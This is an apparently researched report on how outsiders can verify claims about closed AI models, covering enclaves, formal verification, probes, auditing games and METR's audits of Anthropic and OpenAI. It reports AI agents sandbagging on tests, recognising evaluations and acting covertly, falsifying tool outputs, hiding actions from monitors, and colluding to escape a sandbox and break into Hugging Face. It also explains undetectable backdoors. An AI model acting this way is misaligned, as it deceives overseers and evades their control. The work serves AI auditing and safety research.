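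An auditor who doesn't want to rely on one manufacturer can repeat the evaluation on several makers' chips. Schnabl and colleagues point out that faking a result would then require defeating every chip's security, but a flaw in any one chip could leak the weights and the test items. The risk of a leak could also make a developer reluctant to put its best model into an enclave at all.

Model size is another obstacle. The double-blind pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many chips. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues reported that GPU enclaves couldn't yet span several chips. Trask and colleagues still list encrypted clusters as the next step. In a cluster, attackers could also learn details of a model's design from the timing of messages between chips.

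Commercial demand may speed this up. In June 2026, Google announced more confidential-computing hardware (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). The same month, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*) reported that Google and Apple had built a platform for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models on users' private data.

Another option is to trust an institution instead of a chip. Developers submit their models to a NIST programme that tests them on unseen data, and outside experts can submit test sets. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST promises no model will train on the data. This avoids most of the cryptography, but developers must be willing to let a government agency test their models.

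### What an attestation shows

Bicakci, who wants to use enclaves for AI systems that help to assess grant applications, is careful about what they can establish. An attestation can show that the approved model and scoring rules processed an unaltered application, and that nobody changed the output afterwards. It can't show that the decision was a good one. The same limits apply to the six component claims behind M's 85%, even if the whole pipeline runs inside an enclave:

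| Component claim | What the attestation can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The items are sound | The run used these exact items | Whether the answer key is right |
| The harness ran as described | This harness code ran with these settings | Whether the code has bugs |
| M produced the outputs | Weights with this fingerprint produced them | Whether customers get the same weights |
| The grader was right | This grading code ran on these outputs | Whether it recognises correct answers |
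| Nobody dropped any runs | This run finished with this result | Whether there were other runs |
| The arithmetic holds | This code computed the score | Whether it is the average that readers expect |

A fairly simple way to expose dropped runs is to have the enclave publish a record when it starts as well as when it finishes. If someone stops a run or doesn't report it, the log will then have a gap. The developer would also have to agree that only results from logged enclaves count.

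M could also behave differently outside the enclave, where customers may use it with other instructions, tools and safety filters. The signed records in Attestable Audits would show customers that they were using the audited model, but the audit score would still come from the auditor's setup.

Changes during a run are harder to rule out, because an ordinary attestation measures software as it loads and wouldn't detect a later change. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with tests of highly capable models, because if a model altered its own harness, the fingerprint would stop matching and the enclave would shut down. For that to work, the enclave would have to keep measuring while the model runs. The system by Schambach and colleagues takes a step in this direction by measuring the AI application after the operating system has started.

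## Where does white-box verification fail for closed models?

An attestation can show that M's weights produced the 500 answers. It can't show how M would respond to a prompt that nobody tried, or whether M has abilities that it didn't use in the test. White-box methods try to find out by examining the model or training it further. The three main ones need different kinds of access:

| Method | What it can establish | What the auditor needs |
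|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | No input in a defined set leads to a forbidden output | All the weights and the exact design |
| Activation probes | Whether the model's internal state resembles, for example, its state when lying | Activations from at least one layer, and labelled examples |
| Fine-tuning | Whether the model has an ability it didn't show | A way to train the model further |

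Only formal verification needs the complete weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) points out that many methods for reading activations work on one layer at a time. A developer can also let an auditor run probes and fine-tune the model through an interface.

### Proving that an output stays within bounds

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has tested. Take a tiny network with one input, x, which can be anything from −1 to 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

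h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the developer claims that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand values of x would support the claim but not prove it. A verifier instead passes the whole range of x through the network at once. If x is between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, because the calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 at the same time, which can't happen.

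The verifier therefore splits the range at 0. When x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0, so y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0, and y is again at most 1. This proves the claim for every input.

Splitting also makes the method computationally intensive. Each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce over a billion. Modern verifiers calculate tighter bounds and split only where necessary, but they still don't scale well to large networks.

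*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the state of the art in neural network verification. The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and in some of its tasks only one pixel could vary. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, used networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. For these, the tools had to prove that changing each colour value by up to 1/255 would not change the label. DeepSeek V3 has almost 5,000 times as many parameters as the image classifier and nearly nine million times as many as the larger transformer.

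Progress may be quick, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the contest's second-place tool over two months. But verifiers make mistakes, which is why the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their calculations, so a proof may not hold for the software being run when an output is very close to the limit.

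A more basic obstacle is that someone has to write the property as a formula. That is easy for "no small change to this image alters its label", but nobody knows how to do it for "M never helps anyone make a bioweapon", which would require defining every such request and every answer that counts as help. Establishing the 85% by running M on the 500 items takes much less work than proving it formally.

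### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls the simplest kind, the linear probe, "the dumbest possible technique", but adds that more elaborate lie detection methods have generally failed to beat simpler ones.

Suppose a layer has only three neurons. The auditor records their activations while the model gives many honest answers and many lies. The averages are (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) for honest answers and (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) for lies. Subtracting the honest average from the lie average gives (0.6, 0, 0.3), the direction in which lies differ from honest answers.

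To score a new answer, the probe multiplies the answer's activations by these three numbers and adds the results. The average honest answer scores 0.15 and the average lie 0.60, so the auditor might set the threshold halfway between, at 0.375. An answer with activations (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the probe flags it as a lie.

A probe detects whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples it was trained on. If all the lies came from prompts that told the model to lie, the probe may have learned to detect the instruction rather than the lying.

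### How much does deeper access help?

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from access, data and computation. They simulated each auditor with a small neural network that learned an audit task from examples with known answers. They varied how much of the target model the auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had, and ran every combination 64 times.

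In one task, the auditor had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its approval rates for two groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Seeing the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, and using a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing the hidden layers helped little, as expected, because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs.

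Access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In the second task, the developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. A lender could hide discrimination this way by reporting one applicant's decision as another's. The auditor had to identify the substituted responses. When it saw only yes-or-no predictions, its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data and computation it used.

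Averaged over budgets, the classifier's raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the first hidden layer added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer, being closest to the input, retains information about it that later layers lose.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The auditors learned from transcripts in which a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, they reached an AUC of 0.90. Adding access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC to 0.98, and with that layer they reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, on average.

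But these auditors were much worse at detecting other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new ones. When a model chose a wrong answer under pressure without being told to deceive, the auditors did about as well as chance on two of the models. More transcripts usually made the auditors with access to hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, perhaps because they overfit to the original kind.

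Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computation are partly interchangeable, so a developer that refuses access might offer a larger query budget instead. Their results support this for fairness and for one of the four language models, Mistral, where more transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers. For the other three models, access usually helped more than extra data. In the manipulation task, no amount of data could replace access.

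The experiments differ considerably from a real audit. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters each. The lie detectors were trained on replies that researchers had already labelled as honest or false, and an auditor of M is unlikely to have thousands of labelled replies. Goyal and colleagues also acknowledge that a different audit method might do better with the same resources.

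### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and a team of auditors looks for it. The test is more realistic because the auditors don't know what the fault is.

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for the objective found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed. The training data, which is a form of outside-the-box access, may have helped more than the weights did, and there was only one API team, so the result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it is often taken to be.

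*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. Two models underperformed on certain tasks unless the input contained a "password", and the other three were honest. Two of the honest models had odd behaviors meant to attract suspicion, and the third was a small model padded with extra layers to look larger.

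One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model. Another, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. Oak's password was tool descriptions indented by two spaces instead of the usual four, which restored its full ability.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it said that only Cedar should be deployed.

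The probes had flagged Cedar, but they had also flagged an honest model that used too many double negatives. The red team had chosen that habit because it knew deception probes sometimes react to it. The blue team couldn't tell which flags to trust, so it mostly ignored them.

In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak. It therefore finished with two right out of five, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

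Fine-tuning itself worked better than this score suggests. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, but later analysis showed it would have worked. Training on other tests, or training the models not to refuse requests, didn't work.

Honest models sometimes improved after fine-tuning too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This doesn't matter for many audits, because an auditor who wants to know whether M could help someone carry out a cyberattack needs to know what M can do, not why it did badly the first time. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging before they rely on a test result.

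A model that chose to sandbag for its own reasons might be harder to unlock than a password-locked model, or it might reveal its plans in its written reasoning. The rules prohibited the red team from training its models to evade white-box detectors, but a dishonest developer wouldn't follow that rule.

### Black-box tools can win

Auditing games between people are slow, and a team can't play the same one twice. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it. The agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

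| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Share of audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied text-completion prompts | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box tools that used a second model to generate a wide range of prompts. One model had a hidden behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent made this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

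White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group they lowered it by 3.8 points, and no tool of any kind raised it by more than 2.1 points. The agent often misread the tools' output. For example, steering models towards honesty produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time on them.

The results don't show that ordinary API access is enough. Many commercial services don't let customers write the start of the model's answer or have the model write the user's messages, so an auditor of a closed model would have to negotiate for access even to these black-box tools. A stronger agent might also make better use of white-box evidence than Haiku 4.5 did.

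Newer white-box tools are easier to use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the same information. On a benchmark that required agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents did better with the tool than without it, even when they couldn't see the training data.

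However, both parts of the tool start as copies of the target model M, so an auditor would need M's weights and enough computing power to train the copies, or would have to rely on the developer to build the tool.

### Models that recognise tests

These descriptions of activations also revealed a weakness in black-box testing. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the model a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds and didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but the description of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected this kind of unspoken recognition more than 5% of the time, while the rate of written recognition was close to zero in most of them.

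This matters if recognising a test changes what a model does, as it did in experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that The Decoder describes. The models took more covert actions against their instructions when the researchers removed signs of test recognition from their written reasoning, and fewer when the researchers added such signs.

Suppose M misbehaves in 2% of real conversations but in only 0.2% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. The auditor would measure a rate of 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%, less than a fifth of the real rate. Running ten times as many tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 2%. This is probably the strongest argument against treating a larger query budget as a substitute for access.

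Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the model writes down what matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Black-box evidence may therefore become less informative as models improve, which would make white-box access more valuable.

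### What changes when the model is closed

The auditing games mostly used open models, so the researchers could freely inspect or train them. M's developer can withhold the weights, which rules out formal verification and any tool an auditor must build from a copy of M. This may be changing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyse the internals of its models.

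A developer could also keep the weights private and send the auditor activations instead, but those activations might not come from M. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers of activations is harder than changing an answer, although an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the fakes. In their experiment, the dishonest developer ran the real classifier on the wrong input, so they didn't test invented activations.

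A developer could cheat more easily by running a better-behaved model and sending its activations. These would be consistent from one layer to the next because a real network produced them. An auditor without a trusted copy of M needs a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave to link the activations to weights the developer has already committed to.

An auditor who inspects the weights at the developer's office can't tell from that inspection whether customers are using the same weights. Statistical identity tests can't settle this for a closed model, but running the model that serves customers inside a secure enclave could.

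M's behaviour also depends on software outside its weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection around its models, including monitoring and sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach. OpenAI strengthened these protections after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It now relies more on sandboxing during training and more on the model's own alignment once people are using it.

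White-box methods examine only the model. If an auditor fine-tunes the model and finds that it can plan a cyberattack, the public service might still block every such request. A model that looks harmless in isolation could also do damage with the tools and permissions it has when deployed. To cover both cases, the auditor needs access to the filters, tools and monitoring code as well as the weights.

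### Backdoors that full access can't reveal

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable even if the developer hands over everything.

For example, a bank might pay a company to train a loan classifier. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that tells them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan.

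One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company programs the classifier to give the answer the company wants whenever a few inconspicuous digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest. The bank could send queries for years without finding such an application, because finding one would mean forging a signature. Even if the bank obtained some of the altered applications, it couldn't use them to make a new one.

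This version works with any classifier, but it is hidden only from auditors with black-box access, since someone who could read the classifier's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that such a backdoor can survive further training, such as fine-tuning.

Another version survives full inspection. The company uses the agreed data and follows the agreed training algorithm, but it secretly chooses the random numbers that the algorithm starts with so that they contain a hidden pattern. The weights, the training data and even the random numbers would all look normal. To detect the pattern, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

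Replaying the training run wouldn't help, because every step is genuine. To stop the trainer from choosing the random numbers, the auditor can supply them, or several parties can generate them together. Choi and colleagues propose requiring developers to compute the random seed from a fingerprint of the training data, which should also make this trick much harder.

The result also limits formal verification. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoored classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one, even though a small change to any input would reverse the backdoored classifier's answer. A valid proof that a classifier is robust still holds. But an efficient verifier that could certify every robust classifier could also tell the two apart, which contradicts the theorem. Some robust classifiers therefore cannot be certified efficiently.

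The proofs for the version that survives inspection cover only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, so they don't establish that such a backdoor could exist in M. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives defenders a more encouraging result for cases where attackers can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If ordinary training can teach the model to recognise a trigger from those examples, a defender can run the same training and learn the trigger too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it.

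Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. Attack and defence both succeeded when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, and both failed when it depended on a cryptographically hard rule.

This should reassure a developer that worries about outsiders tampering with its data, but it is much less reassuring to an auditor who distrusts the developer. The defender needs as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and an auditor of M may not have any. M's developer also controls the weights and the random numbers, so it can do more than change labels.

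### Can better interpretability tools help?

Cryptography won't protect most faults, so better tools for understanding activations could still find them. But the two best-known interpretability teams have narrowed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. He says that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour and to catch it during training and deployment, and that improving white-box monitoring has become more urgent.

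Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more optimistic. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron directions he examined had one main function, and he thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this an important result but thinks some of the excitement about it went too far. If Cammarata is right, white-box access should make it easier for auditors to work out what individual parts of M respond to. They would still need the developer to grant that access, and they would still have to work out how those parts combine to produce a concealed objective.

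## How have outsiders audited closed AI developers, and on what terms?

Outside auditors usually have no legal right to examine a closed model, so most audits start with a negotiation over what the auditors may see, investigate and publish. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, has negotiated several such audits since 2025 and published their terms.

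These audits usually cover more than a benchmark score. Some developers now write risk reports, in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and cite test results as evidence. If M's developer cited a low score on a hacking test to show that M was safe, the auditor would have to judge both the score and the conclusion drawn from it.

### Reviewing a developer's own argument

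In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, an outside organization (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

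METR's review took about two months. It read the unredacted report, the internal review, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted to rely on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One item was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, had not been penalised for mentioning deception.

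The checklist led to a correction. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR prompted this correction by asking a precise question, without running any test.

METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts agreed. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview is weak evidence because it could easily miss a false answer. If a third of the relevant staff knew an answer was false, one random interview would have a 33% chance of reaching someone who knew, and six would have a 91% chance. Even then, that person would have to speak up.

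METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computation went into each model, which were used to judge whether Opus 4 was dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic's report overstated some of its evidence. In particular, Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning this in its reasoning.

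Later reviews were less favourable. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) published a review, and an updated version of it, of another Anthropic report arguing that Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

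In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

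The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made its monitoring of models look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a legitimate reason for each omission, but someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view.

### Four companies in one report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. They also supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it highly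 robust against security and monitoring.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

METR let any company withdraw without an announcement until the company had approved the use of its confidential information. A company that disliked METR's private report on it could therefore have kept itself out of the public one. There is no sign that this happened, but outsiders can't rule it out, just as they can't tell from a published benchmark score whether the developer discarded other runs.

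METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies affected what it published. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they are wrong, but readers shouldn't infer much from the absence of criticism of a particular company.

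### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed example of an audit's design is the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

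On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their main actions, in order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

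The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Several of METR's other questions were out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope.

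The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit it supplied 1,196, which were all the ExploitGym transcripts from the two models involved that dated from the relevant week and contained the address of the agents' main message board. This simpler rule was better for an audit because it left OpenAI less discretion over what to include. The two sets overlapped, and together they held about 1,300 different transcripts.

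Wijk and colleagues then tested whether the set was complete by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. With a sample of 100, up to 3% of the activity could still be missing even if every message had matched. An auditor could use the same method on M's benchmark by drawing random entries from the server's usage records and looking for the matching transcripts, which might expose runs that the developer had dropped.

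### What the investigators couldn't establish

Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool outputs. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious, but the team can't rule out subtler ones it missed. Agents could also have altered the message records, because OpenAI copied them on July 20 and later reported that agents had gained administrator rights on the relevant computers by July 19. The investigators think it unlikely that agents made any important changes. Regular hash commitments, stored where the agents couldn't reach them, would have exposed any later change.

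The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable even to its own researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. In some cases they relied on OpenAI's assurances, for example that they had missed no critical steps between June 26 and July 6.

The investigators struggled most with the volume of material. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when drafting a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

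The agents doing the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Their analysis tended to reflect the perspective of whichever agent they were reading about. In an interview with The Indian Express for *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the analysis "very credulous". The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have. An auditor could reduce this problem by having another company's model read the same transcripts, if the developer allowed that company to process them.

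### What critics objected to

The Indian Express complains that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the investigation to one week, although the agents' hacking had gone unnoticed for about two months. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the whole period in less depth. The investigators didn't see that report before publication, and their scope didn't include checking its claims.

The objection to the scope seems justified, because the investigators had agreed not to assess why OpenAI's safeguards failed for so long. That may be the most useful question for anyone deciding whether to trust the company with more capable models. The objection to the short visits is weaker, because OpenAI kept extending them and supplied more data each time. Wijk and colleagues thank the company for its openness and think the exercise sets a strong precedent.

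METR had asked for more in the proposal that The Decoder describes. It wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. They could then repeat an incident under different conditions and test whether a particular type of training had caused the behaviour. Investigators can't do either with transcripts alone, which only record what the agents did on one occasion.

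### Working inside the company

While that investigation was under way, METR and Redwood each had a researcher at OpenAI for a different purpose. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the pilot review, which ran from July 21 to August 11. The two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them stayed in the building.

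The evaluators found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. Their findings describe the system as it was on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the pilot.

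Anthropic has since gone further and begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material, or the models' architecture.

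METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report.

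In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

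Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine has its own interest, but its main criticism rests on the published terms. If a developer chooses the interviewees, it can avoid the people most likely to contradict it. The same problem arises if the developer chooses which transcripts an auditor may read.

### Who controls the public version

A developer can also influence an audit after the evaluators have finished. The terms have varied a good deal, even for the same evaluator:

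| Audit | What the developer could do to the public report | What the evaluators could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Check it for confidential information (Anthropic changed nothing) | Their opinion of the redactions in Anthropic's own report |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise information about itself, but not block the report | Redactions, which METR noted only if highly relevant to its conclusions |
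| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report, October 2026 | Redact or veto it (Anthropic did neither) | That Anthropic had made no redactions |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, published October 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing about the redactions |
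| METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Make narrowly defined redactions, with no veto over findings | Their objections to a redaction, without the hidden details |

The monitoring pilot had the most restrictive terms for readers. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a short summary, and the evaluators couldn't say what OpenAI had cut. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

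Even when evaluators can disclose redactions, the public may see very little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports its main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

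Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up too, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This argument is reasonable for these details, but it would be much less persuasive for withholding the number of times a developer ran a benchmark, which wouldn't help a competitor build anything.

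Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence. METR explains that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to weigh it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Another evaluator might have disagreed, and outsiders can't check METR's conclusions without seeing the same evidence.

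### Who pays and who chooses

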